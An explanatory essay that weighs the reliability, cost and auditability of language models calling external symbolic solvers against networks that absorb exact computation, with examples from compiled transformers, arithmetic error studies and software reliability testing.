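# Reliability, cost and auditability arguments for keeping external symbolic solvers

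## What external solvers are and why some would keep them

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and adds one of them to the text. Training adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers that hold whatever the model has learned. Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, contrasts these billions or even trillions of learned numbers with the rows and columns in which a database keeps its contents. The model produces the answer to a sum by the same process as a paragraph of prose, and nothing in that process guarantees that the answer is right.

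Ordinary software can offer that guarantee for many problems. An external solver is a separate program that computes exactly, by fixed rules. A language model uses it through a tool call, a request the model writes that makes outside software run. The RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes a single stream of tokens in which the model generates text until it has written a call, an outside system executes the call and inserts the result, and the model continues from there.

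Some researchers want to do without external solvers, so they build or train networks that do exact computation themselves, either in their activations (the intermediate numbers a network produces while it runs) or in the text they generate. This can be called absorbed computation. If it works, the case for external solvers must rest on something other than networks' inability to compute exactly.

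### Four kinds of exact software

The most general external solver is a code interpreter, a program that runs other programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a model adds 3 and 5 by writing `python -c "print(3+5)"`. Generation pauses while an interpreter runs the line, and then the output, `8`, goes into the text. An interpreter follows its rules exactly, even when the program is wrong or the rules give surprising results. For example, Python returns `0.30000000000000004` for `0.1 + 0.2` because it stores decimal fractions in binary and rounds them.

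A computer algebra system works with formulas in symbolic form and converts them to approximate numbers only when the user asks. Given x² − 6x + 4 = 0, it returns 3 − √5 and 3 + √5, where a pocket calculator would give 0.764 and 5.236. Asked to factor x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, it returns (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Mathematica and the free Python library SymPy are examples.

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "a or b", "not a, or b" and "not b, or c". It returns an assignment that meets all of them, here a false, b true and c true, or reports that none exists. Adding the condition "not c" makes the problem unsatisfiable, because the other three force c to be true. An unsatisfiable result covers every possible combination of values, and a solver is sound if it never declares a problem unsatisfiable, or a statement proved, when that is false. Fifty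 variables already allow more than a quadrillion combinations, so a solver cannot try them one by one. Instead, modern solvers derive a new condition from each dead end, which rules out many combinations at once. Szeider (2026) notes in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on joining language models to solvers, that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) extends the method to richer objects such as whole numbers. Given the constraints that x and y are whole numbers, x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, a solver such as Z3 returns x = 7 and y = 3. If the last constraint is changed to x − y = 3, it returns unsatisfiable, because x would have to be 6.5.

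With a proof assistant, a person or a model supplies both a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the software verifies each step. In the proof assistant Lean, the input `theorem t (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b` states that addition of natural numbers does not depend on order and cites a library result as the proof. Lean accepts this input, but it returns an error if the statement is changed to `a + b = a` and the proof stays the same. Proof assistants can find some short proofs automatically, but they mostly check proofs that come from elsewhere.

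### Stating, solving and checking

Using a solver involves three jobs, and different things can go wrong in each.

Szeider's tutorial includes a session in which the model states a problem and separate software solves it. A user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The model writes an encoding, the formal version of the problem that goes to the solver, in the constraint language MiniZinc. The encoding specifies a tour of nine different cities that starts in Vienna and is as short as possible. The solver then returns an order of cities, a total of 1,564 km and a flag that marks the tour as optimal.

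A checker is a small program that decides whether a proposed answer or proof is valid, without having to find it. Anyone with the distance table can confirm that the tour visits each city once and that the distances add up to 1,564. Confirming that no shorter tour exists takes more work. With nine cities, a simple program can try all 20,160 distinct round trips, but the number grows so fast that this is infeasible for thirty. The usual remedy is for the solver to produce a certificate, extra data that lets a checker confirm the result independently.

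None of this shows whether the encoding captured what the user wanted. Szeider quotes the constraint-programming researcher Eugene Freuder, who in 1997 summed up the promise of his field as "The user states the problem, the computer solves it", and argues that stating the problem is the hard part. He observes that everyone can describe a fair timetable in words, but almost nobody can write down the constraints that define "fair". A naive encoding can also run orders of magnitude slower than an expert's.

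Language models now do much of the work of stating problems for solvers, and exact solving does not correct their mistakes. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about documents. A model lists the quantity in question, the facts it has quoted, the units and an arithmetic expression, and a short Python program evaluates the expression to 40 digits. The same expression always gives the same value, but the model can still pick the wrong quantities. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, found the same weakness in a system that writes premises in English, translates them into a logic program and passes the program to a solver. The system scored below the same small model answering in plain prose. Chen blames the translation, because the plain-prose model gathered its facts in the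 same way and the solver applies its rules without error. In some cases one premise gave a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", and the program could not compare them. The models were small and are now several generations old, so the scores themselves mean little today.

The network can help solve problems as well as state them. Szeider's motto is to let the model propose and the solver check. His group's system applies this by asking a model for streamliners, extra constraints that narrow a search but may wrongly exclude some valid solutions. The system tests the suggestions on about 15 easy instances, then runs the best three alongside the original encoding. On a scheduling puzzle about golfers, instances that had gone unsolved for ten hours took three minutes. A bad suggestion wastes only computing time, because the original search is still running and doesn't exclude any solutions.

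### The argument for keeping solvers separate

The argument begins with a concession. Suppose that a network can carry out a solver's computation by itself. Then:

1. The separate solver still errs less, and the evidence for its low error rate is better than the evidence for the network's.
2. The separate solver costs less per exact operation.
3. The separate solver gives answers that a third party can check.
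4. Where mistakes are costly, these gains outweigh the trouble of handing the problem over.

So for work of that kind the solver should stay separate.

Experiments can test the claims about errors, cost and checking separately. If a network matched a solver's error rate, the claims about cost and checking could still hold. The claim about the handover is a judgement about how serious an error would be, which varies with the job. A wrong dose in a hospital matters more than a wrong tip on a restaurant bill. That judgement also has to account for errors the handover introduces, such as Chen's mismatched dates, which a network that did everything internally might avoid.

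The opening concession distinguishes this argument from the most common reason for using tools, which is that networks fail without them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue for that reason in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They gave twelve models puzzles that require turning one arrangement of items into another using a fixed set of operations. The models solved 76–94% of the puzzles with tools and 17–42% with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps in text. A standard search program solves the same puzzles in under a tenth of a second. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and they interpret this as a limit of the architecture. They recommend using tools by default for tasks that need more than about 20 exact steps, and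 keeping short or approximate tasks in the network because a tool's overhead may not be worthwhile for them.

Guo and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now far behind the frontier. The paper also discloses that one of the three researchers works for two AI companies with a possible commercial interest in tool use. More important for the argument, the slides for their conference talk say that their recommendation would change if an architecture could hold exact state past the horizon, or if reasoning without tools matched the 76–94%. The argument in four premises is meant to hold even then.

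Chen comes closer to it, since he compares a separate solver with logical reasoning built into the network and prefers the separate solver. One of his reasons is that its chain of reasoning is easier to follow, while a network of logic gates becomes harder to interpret as it grows. This supports the premise about checking. His other reason, that a separate solver leaves the language model's general abilities intact, applies less well here. The built-in reasoner he tested was a small network made only of logic gates, which had no language abilities. The objection would not apply to a full language model that had also absorbed a solver.

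### Two claims the argument does not make

The argument for keeping external solvers does not depend on networks being unable to compute exactly. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 31 October 2026) gives good evidence that they can, at least in arithmetic. Mohsenvand trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to carry out pencil-and-paper procedures one step at a time. At each step the network sees three cells of a sheet and outputs a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. A conventional program moves the view and writes down the outputs, but it produces none of the result's digits. Each step depends only on the three cells and the current operation, so there are only 2,446 possible cases. The network got all of them right, and Mohsenvand proved in Lean that this is equivalent to being exact on inputs of every length.

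The guarantee depends on that conventional program, which lays out the numbers and controls the outer loops, and he did not verify it in Lean. For arithmetic, the premise about errors is therefore much weaker against a network built this way, though it remains strong against a general model working in text. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the ten other models he tried, answered 217 of 220 test problems correctly. Its three wrong answers, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, were complete and in the same form as the correct ones. The premise about cost holds up better in the experiment. The certified network took a median of two seconds on a laptop to add or subtract numbers of up to 20 digits, which an ordinary program does in well under a millionth of a second.

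The argument for keeping external solvers also doesn't depend on whether they lead to general intelligence. Someone who doubts that they do can still want a SAT solver to verify a circuit. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, does argue that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is a way towards artificial general intelligence, and he counts both networks that reason internally and hybrids with a separate symbolic part as neurosymbolic.

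### Who would rather do without them

The main reasons against separate solvers come from three places.

- Tzamos, writing with colleagues at the company Percepta, objects that when a model uses tools the capability "still lives outside the model". Humans cannot fly, he writes, and building aeroplanes did not change that. His group's answer is a compiled transformer, a network whose weights are set by construction so that it executes a known program, in this case an interpreter.
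- Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, holds that systems without tool calls are simpler and easier to maintain, and that it is preferable to solve problems without them when possible.
- Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reads seventy years of AI research as a series of defeats for built-in human knowledge. It helps at first, then progress levels off, and general methods that use ever more computation win.

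Someone who wants to keep solvers can accept Tzamos's aeroplane analogy, since a person who has to cross an ocean does not need to be able to fly. His other objection, that tool use is opaque, bears directly on the premise about checking. He says the model hands over control and gets back a black-box answer, whereas a network that runs the program itself writes every intermediate step into its output. Chen finds the separate solver more transparent. Part of the disagreement is about whether the process should be transparent to the model or to an outsider. The model receives the `8` without any working, but an outsider can run the same line of Python on another machine and compare the results.

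Sato is less opposed to the argument than he seems. The same paper documents a leading model failing on very small problems without tools, and Sato grants that an agent with a calculator may have no upper limit on the multiplications it gets right. He worries about the handover between model and tool. The model may misjudge whether to call the tool, skip the call to save space in a long task, or make a mistake when working the result into its answer. These problems count against the premise that the gains outweigh the trouble, but they do not make the network any better at multiplication.

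Sutton's essay does not mention external solvers, so applying it to them takes some interpretation. He names two methods that keep improving as computation grows, search and learning, and his opening example is the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 by massive search. A SAT solver is also a search program. His warning is about what researchers build into an agent, and a solver that a trained model calls when needed is not built in. The warning fits better where people hand-write the rules for when to call the solver and how to phrase the problem, because a model could learn both.

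## Three ways a network can absorb exact computation

A network could take over a solver's work in three ways, which the product 47 × 36 illustrates. It could use a learned shortcut, outputting 1692 at once because training has given it a direct route from the question to the answer. It could follow a written-out procedure, generating 47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282 as text and then adding them. Or it could run a compiled program, without any learning, because its builders have calculated weights that implement multiplication.

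Systems can combine them. In Mohsenvand's arithmetic network each step is a learned shortcut, and the whole sum is a written-out procedure.

### What would count as having absorbed a solver

A network that has absorbed a solver must correctly answer every problem in the solver's input language, including those with no solution, within limits of time and memory. A high score on typical problems does not show that it can do this.

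Of the three, a learned shortcut needs the most evidence. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it outputs a token, so a shortcut has to fit into a fixed number of consecutive operations, however large the problem is. Some problems allow this. *ALTA*, a 2025 paper on a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, gives constructions for addition and for parity (whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones) that work at any length without written intermediate steps. The compiler can also target networks that repeat their layers, which relaxes the limit. For SAT problems, though, nobody knows a method that settles every large instance in a small fixed number of steps, and a network that outputs only "unsatisfiable" gives no steps to check. Showing that such a network is reliable would take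 either correct verdicts on formulas that are much larger than its training examples and different in kind, or a proof about its weights.

Writing the steps out removes the fixed limit, since each new token brings another pass through the layers. In principle this is enough to run any program. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) proves that a transformer with a restricted form of attention (the mechanism for reading earlier tokens) can imitate any program on a word-RAM, an idealised computer with registers and numbered memory cells. The transformer writes tokens that record each change to the registers, the memory and the current position in the program. The number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of steps times the word size. In a related construction from *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), every line of the program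 has its own group of attention heads. All the groups work in parallel, and a gate passes on only what the current line needs.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but a trained model must still be tested to see whether it has them. The model must choose each step and copy every intermediate result correctly for as many steps as the solver takes, which can be millions.

A compiled program needs a different kind of evidence, because the builders know which program the weights are meant to run. They have to show that the weights run it correctly on every input in a stated range, despite rounding, and that the program itself is correct. Tzamos claims that if the solver his group's interpreter runs is correct, the transformer's execution of it is also correct. If he is right, the network has a solver's accuracy from the start, which makes this the hardest case for anyone who wants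 to keep solvers separate.

### A computer in the weights

Percepta's compiled transformer, which Tzamos and his colleagues described in March 2026, contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that compilers translate C and other languages into. The weights hold only the interpreter, and the program arrives as input tokens, so the same network can run a Sudoku solver and then a different program.

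The input for adding 3 and 5 has four instructions: put 3 on the stack, put 5 on the stack, add, and output. The stack is a pile of numbers, and each instruction takes its operands from the top and leaves any result there. The network then generates a trace, a record of the run. For the addition, it writes the four bytes of the result, `08 00 00 00`, and then a commit token recording that the stack's height changed by −1, because the addition removes two numbers and leaves one. No instruction needs more than these five tokens.

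A processor overwrites its memory as it runs, but a transformer cannot change tokens it has already produced. The trace only grows, so the network has to use attention heads to read back through the trace and reconstruct the machine's current state. For every earlier token, a head stores a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The current token supplies a query. The head multiplies the query by each key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get a score for that key. Ordinary attention returns a mixture of all the values, weighted by a function of the scores called softmax. Percepta's construction uses hard-max attention, which returns only the value whose key scores highest, or the average of the tied values if several keys tie.

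The network carries 36 numbers per token between layers. Each of its 7 layers has 18 heads, so each head gets two numbers and every key is a point in a plane.

Some attention heads keep running sums. If all the keys are the same, the scores tie and the head returns the average of the values. Multiplying that average by the number of entries gives the sum. In the example, the stack height changes by +1, +1 and −1. The average is 1/3, and three times that is 1, so the stack now holds one number, the 8. The same method tracks the instruction pointer, which marks the next instruction to run.

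Other heads look up memory. A value stored at address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a lookup of address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is then 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)². It is highest when j = i and falls off with the square of the distance. For a lookup of address 3:

| Address j | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 |
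| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 |

At least one circulating copy of the post prints the key as (2j, j²). This must be a mistake, because the scores at addresses 2, 3 and 4 would then be 16, 27 and 40, and the highest address would always score highest. Tzamos also calls the j² term a penalty, which fits only −j².

Tzamos also does not explain how the construction retrieves the most recent value when a program writes to the same address more than once. Those writes all have the same key. If a program stores 5 at address 3 and later stores 9 there, the two entries tie, and the rule for ties gives 7 instead of 9. The construction needs some further device that favours later writes.

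Comparing a query with every key takes longer as the trace grows, but keys in a plane can be searched faster. The best key for a query is the point farthest in the query's direction, which always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. A program can search an ordered outline by repeated halving, so a million points need about 20 comparisons. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) reports an independent rebuild and calls the talk of hulls slightly misleading. Every point (2j, −j²) lies on the hull, so the hull doesn't narrow the search. The search is fast because the scores rise to a single peak and then fall. At 50,000 entries, the rebuild's search was 35 times as fast as a full scan.

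Once the heads have fetched the operands, the feed-forward part of a layer has to compute with them. Tzamos says little about this step, but other compiled transformers use a simple method. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers z and t, relu(z − t + 1) − relu(z − t) is exactly 1 if z is at least t and 0 if not. With t = 3, z = 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1 and z = 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0. Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, computes each bit of a subtraction from three such pairs of relus. He proves the formula correct and also checks it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. His machine carries out each of its 22 kinds of instruction by preparing the inputs to that same subtraction.

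### Where the arithmetic runs out

The lookup is exact in theory, but computers store its scores in a limited number of bits. The usual 32-bit format represents every whole number only up to 16,777,216, which is 4,096 squared. Above that it can represent only even numbers, and at larger values only multiples of four. A lookup of address 4,097 should score 16,785,409 for that address and 16,785,408 for each neighbouring one, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 16,785,408 for all three. The head would then average three unrelated values and return the result with no sign of an error.

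The limit is on the size of memory addresses, not on running time, so a program that loops a million times over a few hundred memory cells can stay below it. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit rises to about 95 million. Tzamos does not discuss precision, so his universal guarantee depends on a condition he does not state.

Other builders avoid large scores. Turkcan writes each address as a row of bits, with −1 in place of 0. In three bits, address 3 is (−1, 1, 1), which scores 3 against itself, 1 against address 2 and −3 against address 4. His default machine uses ten bits, so a match scores 10 and the closest wrong address scores 8. The gap stays at two however many bits the addresses have. Keys written this way are not points in a plane, so the hull search does not apply to them. His last layer also resets any memory value that has drifted to within 0.1 of +1 or −1. The default machine has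 only 64 memory cells.

*LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) has a tighter limit because it adds compiled layers to an existing language model that uses a 16-bit format, in which whole numbers are reliably exact only up to 256. Chawla and Dhiman constrain the computation in advance so that no intermediate value needs to exceed that limit.

Brösamle replaces the comparison of attention scores with exact matching. His keys and queries are vectors of +1 and −1, and a head returns the value of the latest key that matches the query exactly, or zero if none does. When several writes go to the same address, the latest one therefore counts. An ordinary dictionary data structure can do the lookup with one search and one insertion per token, regardless of text length.

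### Demonstrations, rebuilds and later code

Percepta's main demonstration was a Sudoku solver written as an ordinary program and executed inside the transformer. Tzamos reports that it scored 100% on difficult Sudoku benchmarks and correctly solved a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. A summary at daily.dev lists a second demonstration, the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing of two sets of items with the lowest total cost. It ran at more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU, though the same program would run far faster directly on an ordinary processor. A faithful interpreter running a correct solver should get a perfect Sudoku score, so the result is evidence for the construction but doesn't show whether networks can learn Sudoku.

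Readers complained that the post was thin. It did not describe a training procedure or compare the system with a language model that calls a fast interpreter, and at first there was no code. Its wording also caused some confusion, since Tzamos writes of a "compiled" solver but also says that the model "learns" an interpreter.

The code resolves the question about training, though not the complaint about benchmarks. By 25 March 2026, Percepta had published a repository called transformer-vm, with the description "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". *mlx-transformer-vm*, a partial port by an outside programmer, lists the original's components: a language for describing the computation as a graph, an exact evaluator for that graph, a scheduler, and "analytical weight construction". None of these is a training step. The scheduler's file is named after mixed-integer linear programming,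 a kind of optimisation problem that people normally give to external solvers. The builders may well have used such a solver to lay out the network, even though the network is meant to make external solvers unnecessary.

The rebuild described on austegard.com began before any code was available. A software architect with no background in machine-learning research directed an AI system, and the two built the network in a day and a half without a graphics processor. It had 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters. On every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, its trace matched a reference interpreter's token for token. This confirms the basic mechanism but is weaker evidence that every instruction is right. The same pair seem to have written both the network and the interpreter, so if they misunderstood an instruction, the traces would still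 match. *llm-as-computer*, by oaustegard, documents a later version with 55 instructions modelled on WebAssembly's, a way to run C programs, and runs of 1.2 million steps.

Another model in the same line, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, has 258,000 parameters and needs custom code to run, because some of its heads take the maximum and others take sums. Tzamos presents his own network as a completely standard PyTorch transformer. The code he prints calls PyTorch's standard attention, but that function mixes values by softmax and the construction depends on taking the maximum, so the standard layers have to be run in a nonstandard way.

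The rebuilders also tried to train a network to do the same job, which Percepta had not claimed to do. The best version produced 39 perfect traces out of 50. It learned to fetch both operands from the stack but not to add them while also handling the other instructions. When they went back to calculating the weights, everything worked at once. This was one small experiment, and Mohsenvand's later result shows that training can reach exact arithmetic when each step is small enough. Still, the experiment illustrates that training can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist.

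Compiled computers existed before 2026: *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed how to set a transformer's weights so that, when placed in a loop, it runs programs supplied in its input. According to Turkcan, that design needed ten layers for a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. His machine fits 22 instructions into eight layers. It also keeps its whole state in a table of fixed size, whereas Percepta's trace grows with every step.

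More recent projects attach such machines to working language models. Chawla and Dhiman describe Qwenputer, which adds a complete 32-bit processor to Qwen3.5-4B as extra layers, and QwenPU, which extends that processor enough to run a second, very small language model as a C program. Their own system doesn't use a processor. They train a small network to write children's stories one character at a time, under constraints that keep its arithmetic exact, and then compile it directly into 40 layers placed in front of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

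### Why Percepta wants the computation inside

Tzamos writes that a system that cannot compute "cannot truly internalize what computation is". His own network is a poor example of internalising computation, because it runs WebAssembly but has no command of language. It cannot take a question in English and decide which program would answer it. He describes a model that writes a program and then executes it in the same stream of text, but he demonstrates only the execution. His preference for visible steps matters mainly for auditing.

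Percepta's more distinctive reason for running programs inside the network is that training could adjust how the model uses them. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. When a model calls an external solver, the gradient stops at the call. If the program runs inside the network, gradients could in principle pass through it, so training could adjust the model's use of the program along with everything else. According to austegard.com, this may decide whether compiled programs are useful at all, since a model could otherwise call a WebAssembly program. There are other ways to get gradients through a program. Turkcan cites work by Saldyt and Kambhampati that added memory and basic operations to Llama 3 by compiling algorithms into differentiable libraries.

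Exact computation is also hard to train with gradients. A small change to a query usually leaves the same key in first place, so the output does not move and the gradient with respect to the choice is zero. When a different key takes first place, the output jumps. Brösamle ran into this when he trained networks whose lookups are exact. With exact matching from the start, most queries matched nothing, the heads returned zeros and learning suffered. He had to begin with a soft approximation and harden it gradually, and to use a made-up gradient for the step that turns numbers into bits. The resulting language models, with up to 834 million parameters, did about as well as ordinary transformers of roughly half their size. Training through a whole program run would also require a way to score partly correct runs, and Percepta has not published one.

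Tzamos also hopes that AI systems can grow the way software does, by adding modules without retraining the whole system. Chawla and Dhiman found some evidence for this. After they inserted their story generator, the host model gave the same continuation as before on 15 of 16 test prompts.

### A network's ability, or a program on odd hardware

Critics of Percepta's post saw the system as an ordinary virtual machine built in an inconvenient place. Defenders replied that developers could freeze the program's weights and train the connections between them and the rest of a model. The documentation of llm-as-computer argues that its system "isn't just a regular interpreter with extra steps" because every memory read is a dot product followed by a choice of the maximum, the same mechanism that runs in every transformer.

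That argument proves less than it seems to. The machine is built from multiplications and maxima, as a processor is built from transistors, but we don't call a spreadsheet an ability of transistors. The critics' test, which is to remove the network and see whether anything changes, is also inconclusive. A calculator could replace a network that had learned to add perfectly, and we would still say that the network could add. Removing the network from Turkcan's machine changes nothing in the output, since an ordinary interpreter that bypasses the transformer gives identical results on all his tested programs. In addition, 99.9% of the transformer's weights are zero.

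Brösamle also proves the converse of his first result: a word-RAM can run one of his transformers with an amount of computation per token that does not depend on the length of the text. Each kind of machine can imitate the other with modest overhead, so the type of computation cannot separate neural from symbolic systems either, at least for his transformers.

Origin looks more promising, since these weights came from a compiler rather than from training. But if training happened to arrive at exactly the weights a compiler would write, one copy would oddly count as having the ability and an identical copy would not. Chawla and Dhiman's story generator is also hard to classify by origin, because it learned to write from 50 million characters of stories and a compiler then put it where it is.

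A better test is what the learned part of the model can do with the program. Percepta's network has no learned part. Chawla and Dhiman's system has one, but it shares no learned weights with the compiled layers, and the two take turns. The compiled layers output zero while the host model handles ordinary text, and the host's layers add nothing while the story runs. A separate routing program compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no" to decide whether to start a story. Chawla and Dhiman call the result an internal story-generation tool, which seems right, since it is a tool that ships in the same file as the model.

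By this test, the compiled transformers built so far are symbolic programs running on unusual hardware. They would become a network's own ability if learned layers could pass partly formed problems to the program and use its intermediate results while still working on an answer, as in the hybrid of fast and slow paths that Tzamos proposes. A compiled interpreter can match an external solver's error rate because, like the solver, it faithfully runs a program that someone wrote. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that learned shortcuts or written-out procedures are reliable, since those must reach a low error rate through training.

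## What an error rate near zero requires

The error rate that training has to reach depends on the length of the task. The error per step is the chance of getting one elementary operation wrong, such as one column of a long addition, and the error per task is the chance of getting the final answer wrong.

If one wrong step spoils the answer, and each step fails independently with probability e, then n steps all succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A model that errs once in 1,000 steps gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time:

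| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

To finish a million steps with 99% reliability, a system can make an error on only about one step in 100 million. Ordinary computers have a far lower error rate. A processor core carries out billions of elementary operations a second, and if one in a billion went wrong, most programs would fail within a second or so.

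### Errors that compound and errors that recur

The formula assumes that mistakes occur at random and are never corrected. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested the first assumption on addition. They gave seven systems pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, 100 pairs at each length, and asked for only the answer. Many mistakes fell in columns that add up to exactly 9, where the model carried a 1 it should not have, or exactly 10, where it failed to carry. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10. For sums with exactly 15 such columns, the researchers fitted a single error probability for each model and compared the position of the first mistake with the formula's prediction. The match was close for Gemma 3 27B and rougher for the others, several of which did better than predicted on the last of these columns.

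GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead failed mostly by misaligning the two numbers before adding them, which ruins the whole result. GPT-5 did this less often when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser splits digits into groups of three, and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. Because these mistakes come from the form of the input rather than chance, the formula describes the model's average but can be badly wrong about a particular sum.

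### What testing can show

Suppose a system passes N tests without a failure, and the tests are a random sample of the problems it will meet in use. If its true error rate were p, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, the error rate is below 3/N. At that confidence level, 300 tests without a failure are enough to show a rate below 1%. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion, or 95 years at one test per second. A single failure among the N tests raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

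Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Broster calls this figure "oft-quoted" in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry. For a function that operates continuously, the strictest of its four integrity levels allows between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. Showing a rate of one in a billion by testing alone would require running a thousand copies of a program day and night for over 340 years without a failure.

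In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical testing cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software, because it would take an exorbitant amount of testing. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become less frequent as programmers fix bugs, do not remove the need for that testing.

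Operating experience can demonstrate weaker targets. The second-strictest level of IEC 61508 tolerates up to one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and 10,000 installations can collect the required 30 million failure-free hours in about four months. Those hours count only if the installations run the same version of the program and use it as the new user will. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that only following a standard can mean missing a chance to reduce risk.

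Sometimes the error rate can be calculated instead of measured. Broster's example is a computation that may randomly overrun its time limit. A reliable method gives the probability of an overrun even when it is well below one in a billion. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers is a simpler case. Each round draws a random number and, if the candidate is not prime, detects this with a probability of at least 3/4. The probability that fifteen rounds all miss a non-prime is at most (1/4)¹⁵, just under one in a billion.

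A proof gives a stronger guarantee than testing a sample because it covers every input. Mohsenvand's arithmetic network passed all 2,446 of its possible cases, so its error rate on them is zero. If those cases had been a random sample from a larger set, the same result would still be consistent with an error rate of 0.12%.

The testing bound applies equally to external solvers. Nobody can establish a one-in-a-billion error rate for a SAT solver by running it, and solvers do have bugs. Any stronger evidence for a solver than for a network has to come from the solver's code, from proofs about that code, or from checks on each answer.

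### The first mistake

Average accuracy says little about where a model starts to fail. Sato measures the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model answers every instance correctly, with a fixed prompt and with the model always choosing its most probable token. His January 2026 results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Problem | Measure of size | Horizon | Failure at the next size |
|---|---|---|---|
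| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82: answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
| Parity of a string of bits | Length | 4 | 11000: answered odd instead of even |
| Balanced parentheses | Length | 10 | Called an unbalanced string of 11 characters balanced |
| Fewest colours for a network of points | Number of points | 4 | Answered three colours where two are enough |

The parentheses error is the strangest, since no string with an odd number of parentheses can balance. A horizon of 126 is better than it may look, because it covers all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126.

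The prompts required immediate answers (the one for multiplication included "Answer with only the integer"), so these horizons describe learned shortcuts rather than written-out work. Sato also informally tried the parentheses problem in the web interface on GPT-5.2-Thinking, which reasons in text first. It often gave the wrong answer too, though its answers varied from one attempt to the next.

A model can have high accuracy and still have a short horizon. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, got 98.6% of the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 right, but its horizon was only 42, because the horizon depends only on the smallest product it got wrong. Its 141 mistakes were concentrated among the larger products. At a uniform error rate of 1.4%, about 25 would have fallen among the 1,764 products up to 42 × 42, but none did. Of the 141 wrong answers, 127 were off by a multiple of ten from 10 to 100,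 the kind of mistake a person makes when carrying.

Qwen2.5-32B had the same accuracy and a horizon of 33. Among its mistakes, it gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986. Sato takes the pattern as a sign that larger models rely less on remembered products and more on something like a procedure. The smallest models' success depended noticeably on how often a product appeared in a large collection of web text, while the largest models' success hardly depended on it. A model that works from memory has gaps in unpredictable places, and even a 1% rate of such errors would probably put a mistake among the first hundred products.

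The horizon applies only to the prompt used to measure it, so smaller problems may still fail with a different wording. Qwen2.5-3B had a horizon of 15 with Sato's standard wording but failed at size 13 with another. He recommends testing several wordings and relying only on the lowest horizon in critical work. Exhaustive testing also requires more resources as models improve, and he expects that mathematical methods will have to replace it.

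Nobody seems to have published a horizon for a model newer than GPT-5.2. But GPT-6.1 Sol failed on a sum of 300 digits in Mohsenvand's October 2026 test, so its horizon for addition is shorter than that.

### Longer chains in smaller pieces

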